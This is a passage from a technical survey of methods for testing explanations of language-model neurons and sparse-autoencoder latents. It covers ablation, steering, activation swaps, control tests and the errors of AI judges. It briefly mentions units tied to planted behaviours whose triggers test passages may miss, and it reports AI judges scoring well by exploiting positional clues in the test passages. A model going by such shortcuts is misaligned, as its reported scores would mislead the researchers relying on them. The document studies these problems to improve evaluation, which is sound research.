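Each result should include the number of passages and documents it is based on, and the unit's firing rate, so that readers can estimate precision on natural text. A team that can't run all five tests on every unit could run detection on all of them and the other tests only on units that matter to a safety claim. It should repeat those other tests with new passages before relying on the results. If a search has found only three passages that activate a unit, the catalogue should list them and leave the score blank.

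## Testing what the neuron does to the model's output

Detection, fuzzing and simulation all test how well an explanation predicts when a unit fires. They don't test how the firing affects the rest of the model, and a network can carry information that it never uses. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers on the activations of a few GPT-2 XL neurons to predict whether a passage fitted a given explanation. The classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.73 with the 16 neurons whose own explanations were most similar to the given one, and 0.69 with 16 random neurons. Since almost any 16 neurons contain some information about a concept, finding such information in a neuron is weak evidence that the model relies on that neuron for the concept.

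To learn what a unit is for, a researcher has to predict how the model's output depends on it and then check. There are four main ways to do this, from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What the researcher does | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Converts the unit's output vector into tokens | The unit could promote those tokens |
| Ablation | Switches the unit off on inputs that make it fire | The output on those inputs depends on the unit |
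| Steering | Raises its activation on inputs that don't make it fire | The unit can produce the effect in a new context |
| Swap | Gives the unit the activation it had on another input | The unit carries the specific information that the explanation names |

### Reading the output vector

Whenever a neuron fires, it adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. A researcher can therefore check which words that vector promotes without finding text that makes the neuron fire. The simplest method is the logit lens, which converts the vector directly into token scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used this method, but it treats every neuron as if it were in the last layer, so it often produces nonsense for neurons in earlier layers.

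Shone and Dunlap used a newer method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which comes from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It measures how a tiny change to the stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the final stream at that position and all later ones. It then averages the answer over positions and a thousand prompts:

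$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Apart from a final rescaling, the token scores for an output vector $v$ are $W_U J_\ell v$, where $W_U$ is the matrix that the logit lens also uses. Because the average in $J_\ell$ includes later positions, these scores can be high for a word that the model is likely to output several tokens later.

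The "John" neuron shows why the sign of the activation matters. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the network subtracts the neuron's output vector. The neuron therefore promotes the lowest-scoring words, and someone who read only the highest-scoring words would see what it suppresses.

The neuron also looks much simpler from its output than from its inputs. It adds "John" both in passages about a password-cracking tool and in passages about the writer of a Gospel. These subjects have little in common, so a list of the passages makes the neuron seem polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

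Examining a neuron's output vector can help researchers find rare features because the vector doesn't depend on how often the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires on dates and, very occasionally, on a particular chemical. If its activation has the same sign in both cases, it pushes the residual stream in the same direction. Either that push is useful in both contexts, or later layers treat it differently depending on the context. If the chemical's name is among the tokens the vector promotes, a researcher can discover the neuron's link to the chemical without a passage that mentions it.

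The J-lens can easily miss such a feature, though. It works with single tokens, while the name of a coffee shop usually takes several. Its readings are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. It also averages over a thousand prompts, so if a neuron's output matters only to a later neuron that is off in all of them, the average effect will be close to zero. Some neurons don't promote particular words at all. For example, some neurons in the final layer make the model less confident in whatever it was about to predict.

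*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), an outside review that Anthropic requested, reports that the J-lens's main results also hold on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer still expects many false positives and recommends the lens mainly for generating hypotheses. In October 2026, Anthropic described a version of the lens that sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate average for each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor readings. This version showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

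### Reading latents from the weights

The same idea works for SAE latents. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use only the weights of the SAE and the model. They compare a latent's encoder direction with the vectors for input tokens, which suggests what activates the latent. They compare its decoder direction with the output tokens, which suggests which tokens the latent makes more likely. They also work out how the decoder direction would affect the next layer's attention, by changing either which earlier positions a position attends to or how much later positions attend to it.

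Liu and Deng count a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and vectors, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. On the output side, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma-2 models met these criteria. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none did in the first layers, but over half did in the last. On the input side of the same model, many latents were readable in the early layers, but hardly any were after the first third. An early latent that looks meaningless from its output tokens may therefore have a clear meaning in its input tokens.

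They then checked these readings by ablation. For 100 semantic latents per layer, they took the prompt that activated the latent most strongly, removed the latent, and measured the change in the score of the latent's top token. They compared each with a non-semantic latent that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of the same length. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. Its median effect ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 logits across layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic latent. A drop of 0.8 logits roughly halves a token's odds, and a drop of 7.1 divides them by about 1,200.

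This result is less impressive than it looks because Liu and Deng chose latents that point towards particular tokens, so we would expect removing them to lower those tokens' scores. The attention results are more informative. Removing a latent that they had identified from the weights as important for attention usually changed attention far more than removing its match did, with median ratios from 9 to over 2,000. Such a latent may have no readable tokens, so the lack of them doesn't show that a latent has no effect.

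### Switching a unit off

To ablate a unit, the researcher runs the model on a passage that makes the unit fire, once normally and once with the unit's activation set to zero, and compares the model's predictions. Zero is a reasonable choice for a gated neuron, whose activation is close to zero most of the time. For a unit that is usually active, the average activation is a better replacement because zero would be unusual.

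To test an SAE latent's effect on the output, the researcher should subtract only that latent's contribution from the residual stream. Replacing the whole stream with the SAE's reconstruction would also remove everything the SAE failed to capture, and that loss could account for any change in the output.

The explanation should determine in advance what to measure. If a neuron promotes "John", switching it off should lower the score of "John" relative to other names and have little effect on the grammar. A general rise in prediction error would show only that the neuron has some effect. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when they fire strongly, so results for strong and weak firings should be reported separately.

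A matched comparison like Liu and Deng's is also necessary, because removing any large contribution is likely to change the model's output in some way. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

### Turning a unit up

Steering tests whether a neuron can produce its supposed effect in a context where it is normally inactive. For the "John" neuron, a researcher could take a sentence such as "The man at the door was called" and make the activation more negative. If the explanation is right, "John" should become more likely. Clamping a neuron means holding its activation at a chosen value. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping neurons whose output vectors read as "dog" or "California" changed the probability of those words.

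However, a strong enough push on a neuron can make a model do things that have little to do with the neuron's normal function. The *Neuron Persona Library* is an online catalogue of Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" when researchers pushed each of the model's 442,368 neurons up and then down. About 3.9% of the 884,736 replies identified the model as someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when researchers pushed up one neuron in layer 7.

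This result doesn't show that the neuron specifically represents smallpox. The first push for each neuron was 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream vector at that layer, far more than one neuron out of 12,288 would normally add. If the reply was incoherent, the researchers tried weaker pushes, down to half the length of that vector. About a third of the replies to strong pushes changed when the only difference was which prompts the computer processed together. The clearest personas were more stable, with 536 of 580 reappearing in repeat runs, but the catalogue covers only one question.

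A safer test raises the activation in steps and stops at the highest value seen in real text. The researcher can add random vectors of the same length for comparison. If "John" becomes more likely at ordinary activations and the random vectors don't have this effect, the result probably reflects the neuron's normal function. For a neuron that rarely activates, the highest known activation may come from a few passages, so the right limit is uncertain.

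### Swapping values between inputs

In a swap, the researcher runs two prompts and copies the unit's activation from one into the other. Huang and colleagues use the example prompts "The year after 2000 is" and "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, copying its activation from the first prompt into the second should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The explanation predicts a particular new answer, which is much less likely to appear by chance than a general disruption of the output. The copied activation is also a value the unit really takes, although its combination with the rest of the network's activations may still be unusual.

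Swapping a unit that is simply on or off ablates it in one direction and steers it at a natural strength in the other. Suppose one latent represents a coffee shop, another represents a bakery on a different street, and the model can give both addresses. Turning on the coffee shop latent in a question about the bakery may not be enough to change the answer, because the bakery latent is still active. Exchanging both latents at once is a fairer test. If the model then gives the coffee shop's street, the pair carries the information that the model uses to answer.

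### How GPT-4's most confident explanations did

Huang and colleagues audited OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, testing both what makes a neuron fire and what it does to the output. In their "observational mode", they sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and put each one into a sentence. The researchers also collected text that made the neuron fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fitted the explanation.

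Only 64% of the text that fitted an explanation made the neuron fire, and 50% of the text that made it fire fitted the explanation. One neuron labelled as responding to four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003". The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. Among these 300 explanations, those with higher simulation scores were not more accurate, and the correlation between the score and F1 was −0.1. The 50% figure may be somewhat low, because it counts any activation above zero, while OpenAI wrote the explanations from strong activations.

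For the intervention mode, Huang and colleagues chose a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, that covered about 80,000 of the explanations. They built tasks that depended on each concept, such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense, or naming a country's capital. They then swapped the activations of a growing share of neurons and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. They chose the neurons either at random, by how strongly GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, or by how closely their real activations tracked it on the test inputs.

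On most tasks, the neurons chosen by their explanations did no better than random ones. The exception was numerical expressions, where they beat random neurons but did much worse than those chosen by their real activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the effect, so neurons with a causal role existed, but the explanations did not identify them. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer.

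Huang and colleagues concluded that both English and the single neuron may be poor choices for explaining a model. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", which leaves it unclear what they predict. Another explanation is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and a reader can't tell whether question marks count. Huang and colleagues were more hopeful about explaining groups of neurons in a formal language, such as a programming language.

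### What later studies changed

Shone and Dunlap also found that a single neuron seldom decides an answer. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still work out how the model arrived at it. Some behaviours can be controlled by a small group of neurons. For example, a circuit of about 100 MLP neurons is enough to control a model's answers on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

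Results for single neurons look better when researchers also consider the neurons' outputs. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using their top-activating passages, stored descriptions and J-lens readings. The output vectors of these neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This suggests that part of the failure in the 2023 study came from choosing neurons only by what makes them fire. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the models were different and pushing a model towards a behaviour is easier than replacing one specific answer with another.

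### Backup mechanisms

If several neurons have the same effect on the output, switching off one may seem to change nothing. Suppose three neurons each raise the score of "John" by 2 logits, and with all three active, "John" leads "Luke" by 5 logits. Switching off any one of them leaves "John" ahead by 3, so the answer stays the same. A test that counts only changed answers would show no effect for any of the three, although switching off all of them would change the answer to "Luke".

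Measuring the score for "John" instead of the model's answer would reveal the loss of 2 logits, unless later layers compensate. If a later neuron responds to the weaker signal by adding 1.5 logits to "John", the measured loss falls to 0.5. A researcher can separate the two effects by removing the first neuron while holding the later layers at their original values. The loss is then 2 logits, which is the neuron's direct effect. Subtracting the ordinary loss of 0.5 shows that the later layers made up for 1.5 logits.

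Groups of neurons are harder to test because there are so many. A hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. It is more practical to rank the candidates by attribution, remove them one after another until the answer changes, then put each one back to see whether it was needed. SAE latents and lens directions have the same problem. The reviewer of the J-lens paper expects that removing a lens direction will remove only a fraction of the concept. Subtracting more of the direction might compensate, but would also amplify any error in it.

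### Too few inputs

A researcher studying a rare feature may have only three passages on which to test an ablation. If the score of the predicted word were equally likely to rise or fall in each passage, it would fall in all three by chance one time in eight. It would fall in five out of five passages one time in 32, which is convincing for a unit chosen beforehand. But in a screen of 10,000 units, about 310 with no real effect would pass that test.

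One solution is to write more inputs, as Tigges and colleagues' agents did, but a written passage can make the unit fire without putting the model in a situation where the unit affects the output. A latent for the coffee shop, for example, might affect the output only when someone asks where the shop is. The written passages should include questions and continuations that depend on the concept, as well as simple mentions of it. The few natural passages are best kept for the final test, because the written ones are likely to reflect the explainer's mistakes.

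Swaps are more demanding because the model has to give the right answer before the researcher changes anything. Huang and colleagues used only tasks that GPT-2 XL solved perfectly. A model may recognise a coffee shop's name without knowing its address. A swap based on the address would then fail even if the latent represented the shop perfectly.

### When nothing changes

A null result from ablation shows that, on the inputs tested and with the rest of the model intact, the chosen measure didn't depend noticeably on the unit. It doesn't show that the model never uses the unit. Another unit may have performed the same function, or the effect may have come 50 tokens later, after the researcher stopped measuring. The explanation may also be right about what makes the unit fire even if the unit has no effect. For example, a null result can be strong evidence against "makes the model mention legal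 deadlines" without refuting "fires on legal deadlines".

A null result is more informative if the same test can detect an effect that is known to exist. Otherwise, a researcher can't tell an unimportant neuron from a badly designed task. Huang and colleagues showed that their test could detect an effect, since swapping whole layers changed the answers. They also point out that one task on which a swap works is strong evidence for an explanation, while each failed task only lowers confidence in it, because a swap might still work on an untried task.

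The number of inputs also limits what the test can show. If switching off a unit has no effect on any of 30 passages, the researcher can be 95% confident only that it would affect fewer than about 10% of passages of that kind. That could be enough to drop the unit from a study of ordinary behaviour, but it wouldn't rule out a role in a planted behaviour, because the 30 passages may not include the trigger.

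## Control tests that show when a high score means nothing

A high score means little if the test also gives high scores to things that don't deserve them. A control checks for this by scoring something that should do about as well as guessing, such as an explanation written for a different unit. If it scores much higher, researchers need to find out why before they interpret any other score from that test.

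Each control rules out a different way that a high score could be meaningless. For example, shuffling explanations can show that a judge uses them, but not that the network learned the features they describe.

### Rules that never use the explanation

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) replaced the fuzzing judge, which decides whether marked tokens fit an explanation, with a rule that counts the marks and ignores both the explanation and the words. Chen tested the rule on 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 latents. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that had judged the same passages.

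The rule works because the scoring software marks firing and non-firing passages differently. Each run has 20 firing passages and five non-firing ones. In a firing passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. A non-firing passage has no activations, so the software marks $n$ tokens at random, where $n$ is the average number of active tokens in the firing passages, rounded up. $n$ includes weakly active tokens, which don't get marks in the firing passages, so the non-firing passages have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

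Suppose a latent has activations of 10, 2 and 1 on three tokens of every firing passage and zero on all other tokens. Only the first token reaches the 30% threshold, so each firing passage has one mark. The average number of active tokens is three, so each non-firing passage has three marks. Anyone who knows this can sort the passages perfectly by counting the marks, without reading the text.

The rule answers "no" when a passage has exactly $n$ marks and "yes" otherwise. Since $n$ differs from latent to latent, Chen had to supply it for each run. That gives the rule an unfair advantage, because $n$ comes from the activations in the firing passages, which the judge never sees. Chen therefore also tried rules that use only the marks:

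| Method | First 500 GPT-2 latents | Another 500 GPT-2 latents | 12 Gemma-2-2B latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model judges | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |
| "No" if the passage has $n$ marks | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| "No" if it has the largest number of marks in the run | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| "Yes" if all its marks are next to each other | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |
| "No" if it has the most common number of marks in the run | 0.173 | not tested | 0.442 |

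The last rule does badly because most passages in a run are firing passages, so the most common number of marks is usually theirs. Chen thought of the rules without $n$ after seeing the first results, which could have made those rules look better than they are, but the two that did well did almost as well on 500 new latents. The Gemma results come from only 27 runs, too few to show whether any rule without $n$ beats the judges there.

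Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them by rerunning the scoring software. The reconstruction also reproduced the order of the passages in all 2,030 stored runs, which is good evidence that it is right.

### Other clues in the test passages

A scorer can also get the answer from the position of the marks. Neuronpedia cuts most of its GPT-2 passages so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth of 17 tokens. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked gave a score of 0.979. The score was this high partly because the software restarted its random number generator for each passage, which put the marks in non-firing passages in the same places each time. With truly random positions, the rule would score 0.880. The current version of delphi, EleutherAI's scoring software, has a similar flaw. It always marks the same position in a non-firing passage, and a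 rule that checks only that position scored 0.978.

Simulation has the same problem. On the stored passages, predicting an activation of 1 for the middle token and 0 for all the others gave an average correlation of 0.732.

OpenAI's 2023 test sets contain a different clue, because they mix strongly activating passages with random ones. The data files list each neuron's five strongest passages first. Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five and 0 everywhere else, which gave a correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the explanations. GPT-4 didn't see that order, so it can't have used this trick, but someone can beat its score without identifying which tokens in a passage activate the neuron.

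To show how much of a simulation score comes from choosing the right tokens, Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the passage averages. $B$ is the fraction of the real activations' variance that lies between passages, and $\hat B$ is the same fraction for the predictions. If a judge predicts the same value for every token in a passage, $\hat B$ is 1, so the within-passage part disappears and the score can't exceed $\sqrt{B}$. For OpenAI's neurons, this limit averaged 0.288, so a judge could far exceed GPT-4's score just by recognising which passages activate the neuron, which isn't the skill simulation is supposed to measure.

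### Removing the clues

To remove the clues in fuzzing, researchers can give each non-firing passage the same pattern of marks as one of the firing passages. If $P_+$ and $P_-$ are the distributions of mark patterns in firing and non-firing passages, the balanced accuracy of any rule that uses only the marks is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)\bigr)$$

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no pattern in common. Matching the marks makes TV 0, so no such rule can do better than guessing on average. When Chen rebuilt the GPT-2 passages this way, the counting rule fell to 0.499 and the ninth-token rule to 0.494.

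A judge that relied on the marks should also have done worse on the rebuilt passages. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.861 on the original passages, and its score changed by only 0.001 on the rebuilt ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash was no longer available for this test, but its stored answers suggest it may have used the position clue. It accepted firing passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. These passages may be harder, but Llama accepted them only 4 points less often. Neither judge seems to have used the number of marks.

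Simulation tests can fix this by cutting passages so that the strongest activation is equally likely to fall at any position. When Chen did this with 64-token passages of web text, the middle-token prediction's score fell to 0.003. Anyone recomputing activations on short passages should also include the start-of-text marker. The recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.978 with the stored ones when the marker was included, but only 0.082 when it was left out.

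None of this shows that published rankings are wrong. To test whether the position clue changes how latents rank, Chen used Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 49 latents on both Neuronpedia's passages and the randomly cut ones, and the two rankings correlated at 0.73. The ranking on Neuronpedia's passages correlated less, at 0.51, with a ranking based on the middle-token rule. By a criterion Chen had set in advance, these results didn't establish that the clue had reordered the latents.

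But the test may not be sensitive enough. When Chen planted a position clue for half of the latents, the test detected no harm in 200 attempts. The clue hardly changed the ranking, so there was little harm to find, and we still don't know whether the test would detect a serious reordering.

Chen also rescored one published comparison by Paulo and colleagues, in which an SAE with 131,000 latents scored 0.76 and one with 16,000 scored 0.73. Matching the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. However, the smaller SAE scored slightly higher with Llama under both sets of marks, so this test didn't reproduce the original ranking.

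### Shuffled explanations

Another control gives the judge an explanation of a different latent and changes nothing else. On the randomly cut passages, Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the right explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one. The right explanation did better for 46 of the 49 latents. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller judge than the 70B version, scored 0.194 with the right explanation and 0.019 with a shuffled one.

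Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if two conditions hold. A judge given the right explanation must beat every rule in a preselected set of rules that ignore the explanation, and it must fail to do so when given a shuffled explanation. Jev meets both conditions here, since the best fixed position for all the latents gave a correlation of only 0.015. On Neuronpedia's original passages, however, Jev scored below the middle-token rule even with the right explanations.

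Shuffling can also reveal a bad judge. Two small open models scored 0.012 and 0.000 on OpenAI's neurons, about what they scored with shuffled explanations. A researcher who used only these models might have concluded that the explanations were bad, even though Jev scored 0.197 with the same ones.

Teams that train their own judges should be especially careful. Chen trained a small model on Neuronpedia's passages to predict where latents fire, and it scored 0.526 on new latents. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. It had learned what usually makes latents fire in such passages, including some of the position clue.

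Even an explanation that is too broad can easily outscore a random one. A harder version of the control swaps explanations among latents with similar decoder directions, such as the eleven San Francisco latents. If the swap doesn't lower the scores, the explanations describe only the group rather than the individual latents.

Shuffling is also practical for rare latents, because it doesn't need many firing passages. With only three passages, a researcher can score the latent's own explanation against 19 shuffled ones. If it were no better than the others, it would come first only one time in 20. But it could still describe something the three passages share by chance, so it also needs to be tested on new text.

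### Networks that learned nothing

Even if a judge uses an explanation properly, the explanation may describe something that the network didn't learn. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made copies of each model and replaced the copies' weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the originals and the copies, and had Llama-3.1-70B explain and score 100 latents from each SAE.

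In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained original. The scores fell nearly to chance when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the test could still give low scores.

This difference suggests why the scores are high. A random network hasn't learned anything about the word "file", but if the word always enters as the same vector, it can leave a recognisable trace in later layers. An SAE can then learn a latent for "file", which is easy to explain and score.

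To check how many latents were like this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread across different tokens. If a token accounts for a share $q_i$ of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

A latent that fires only on "file" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as expected if the latents there represent more abstract things. Entropy generally stayed lower in the random copies. High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is meaningful, because latents from the control with constantly changing token vectors also had high entropy.

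Several researchers replied that the result was more informative about the scores than about SAEs. In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter noted that single-token latents are the easiest to explain. All three random-model examples in the paper's appendix were single-token latents. The commenter added that Anthropic had run a similar control in 2023 on a one-layer model. The random version had many single-token latents, but Anthropic's researchers couldn't make much sense of the others.

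Heap and colleagues largely agree. They conclude that a high average score doesn't show that the latents reflect learned computation. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, and they found a wider gap between trained and random networks in smaller models.

A high score for a rare feature can mislead because a latent that fires on one rare word could get an excellent score in a random network too. A simple check is to score the rule "fires whenever this word appears" beside the explanation. If the explanation does no better, the latent may only show that the word was in the text. A latent that fires on a coffee shop described in different ways would be better evidence of learning. Retraining the SAE with another seed can also help, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that hardly any latents from a random GPT-2 reappeared.

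### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. In one, the decoder directions were random and fixed. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder directions, which determine when latents fire, were random and fixed.

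They compared the versions on several measures. A classification test checked how well the best single latent could identify a concept such as a profession or a language. An editing test checked whether changing latents could alter one fact without altering others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language spoken there.

| SAE | Variance explained | Classification | Editing |
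|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted SAEs match fully trained ones, but no single restricted version matches them on every measure. The random decoder comes closest on classification, and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on editing. Across the models and layers they tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 classification comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. They explained more variance in all 30.

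Explanations of latents from the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, where guessing would give 0.50. But explanation scores depend on when a latent fires, which the soft-frozen SAE could still learn, so the random encoder is a better control. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Random firing patterns therefore did lower the scores, although 30% is still a lot for latents whose encoders learned nothing.

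A soft-frozen direction is not completely random either. It can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02, so a direction that can reach 0.6 can still learn a lot. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with such a feature, lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The editing test can give fairly high scores even when the directions can barely move.

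Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not a judgment of SAEs. They recommend training the restricted versions alongside any new SAE design, using several seeds, and reporting the gap between them separately for each measure.

### Testing the scoring formula

A scoring formula may be unable to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Oikarinen and colleagues test for this by removing half of a neuron's correct labels or adding random labels until there are twice as many. A formula passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests. The table gives the share of neurons for which the score fell, averaged over vision and language models.

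| Formula | Labels removed | Labels added |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firing inputs that fit the explanation | 99% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Correlation on strongest and random inputs | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation on a uniform sample | 99% | 100% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |

Balanced accuracy fails mainly on neurons that seldom fire. If a neuron fires on a fraction $p$ of inputs, doubling the labels of a perfect explanation lowers its balanced accuracy by only

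$$\frac{p}{2(1-p)}$$

If the neuron fires on 10% of inputs, the fall is 0.056, but if it fires on 0.1%, the fall is 0.0005, which is too small to pass the test.

The correlation results are a problem for simulation, which usually mixes the passages that activate a neuron most strongly with random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each formula ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones for neurons whose function they already knew. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88 with a uniform sample but only 0.66 with the usual mixture. A uniform sample of practical size would contain no firings of a very rare latent, so adding many near misses is the best substitute.

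Even a formula that passes these tests measures only part of what researchers want to know. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapted simulation to image SAEs and checked it in a user study. The simulation scores didn't correlate with the standard measures of SAE interpretability, and those measures didn't correlate with one another. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) audited a widely used set of SAE tests and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them.

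### Changing settings that shouldn't matter

Researchers often use explanation scores to compare SAE designs. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the effect of SAE design on these scores with the effects of the text source, the random choice of examples, the explainer and the wording. On both language models they studied, these other factors together accounted for more of the variation in scores than SAE design did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variation and SAE design for less than 7%. Design mattered most for detection scores on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 11% of the variation and the text source for 50%.

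The choice of score could also change the conclusion a paper reaches when it compares two designs. Two of the Pythia SAEs differed by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation but only 0.01 on fuzzing.

SAE design may still matter, because the study compared only three designs, with 100 to 267 latents in each condition, one layer per model and a single judge. If those three designs are about equally good, even an accurate score would show little difference between them.

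van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws of examples before drawing conclusions. The reliability of the scores should be at least 0.5, and the top-ranked latents should overlap between draws at least twice as much as chance would predict. Comparing the wording of explanations isn't a substitute, because the explanations stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot.

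A score can pass this stability check and still fail the other controls. Chen points out that a clue present in every version of a test doesn't make the scores vary. A rule that counts marks could give almost the same high score on every draw.

### Control checklist

| Control | Expected result | Conclusion if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Score the same passages with rules that use only marks, positions or passage order | The judge clearly beats every rule | The score may reflect how the software built the test |
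| Give the judge shuffled explanations | Close to chance, and no better than the best of those rules | The score isn't evidence that the explanation is right |
| Use explanations of similar latents | The right explanation scores higher | The explanation describes a group of latents |
| Train an SAE on a copy of the model with random weights | Lower scores, with more latents tied to single tokens | The score doesn't show that the model learned the feature |
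| Train SAEs with random encoder or decoder directions | Lower scores than full training on the same measure | The measure doesn't show that training the SAE found real features |
| Remove half of the correct labels, then separately double their number | The score falls both times | The formula can't detect explanations that are too narrow or too broad |
| Repeat the scoring with new random examples | Reliability of at least 0.5, and top-ranked latents that overlap at least twice as much as chance | The scores can't support a ranking or a choice of individual latents |

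## Measuring and limiting the errors of AI judges

A judge can pass the shuffled-explanation control and still accept many explanations that are only slightly wrong, because shuffled explanations are usually absurd. To measure how often the judge accepts bad explanations and rejects good ones, a team has to compare its verdicts with more reliable verdicts, usually from people.

### How judges go wrong

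Vague explanations are hard to reject because few random passages expose them. In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) note that simulation tends to favour broad explanations. They tested Choi and colleagues' descriptions on a random sample of Llama neurons. Among the 10% with the highest simulation scores, strong activations were less specific to the described concept than in the sample as a whole.

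A judge's instructions can also contribute to errors. Jin and colleagues tell their judge not to interpret an explanation too specifically. This stops it from rejecting good explanations by reading them too literally, but also lets it fill in meaning that the explanation leaves out. Asking a judge to rate explanations directly is even riskier, because it can give a high rating to fluent, confident writing that doesn't fit the unit. Detection and fuzzing limit this risk because software can check the judge's answers against real activations.

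Judges can also have trouble with foreign languages. Puri and colleagues warn that a model may treat English as the default. It might describe a feature that responds to kidney stones only in English text as "kidney stones", but mention the language if the feature responds only in German text. The first explanation is too broad. A test on English passages can't show this, but translating a few passages that activate the feature and measuring its activations on the translations would reveal the error.

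On technical subjects, gaps in a judge's knowledge can raise an explanation's score as well as lower it. In one example from *Explanations that Transfer*, the study of medical search, a passage recommends checking a patient's blood fats and liver function but never uses the word "laboratory". The latent labelled "laboratory" didn't fire on it. A judge with medical knowledge would probably predict that it fires, and the mismatch would rightly lower the explanation's score. If the judge didn't identify these as laboratory tests, it would predict no firing, and the explanation would score higher.

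Language models may also change their answers when the same questions come in a different order. Jin and colleagues' judge receives 15 passages at once and lists those it predicts will activate the latent, so its answer on one passage may depend on the others. Random ordering spreads this effect across passages but doesn't remove it. A team can measure the effect by submitting the same passages in reverse order. If the judge changes 10% of its yes-or-no answers, one answer in each changed pair must be wrong, so its average error rate over the two orders is at least 5%.

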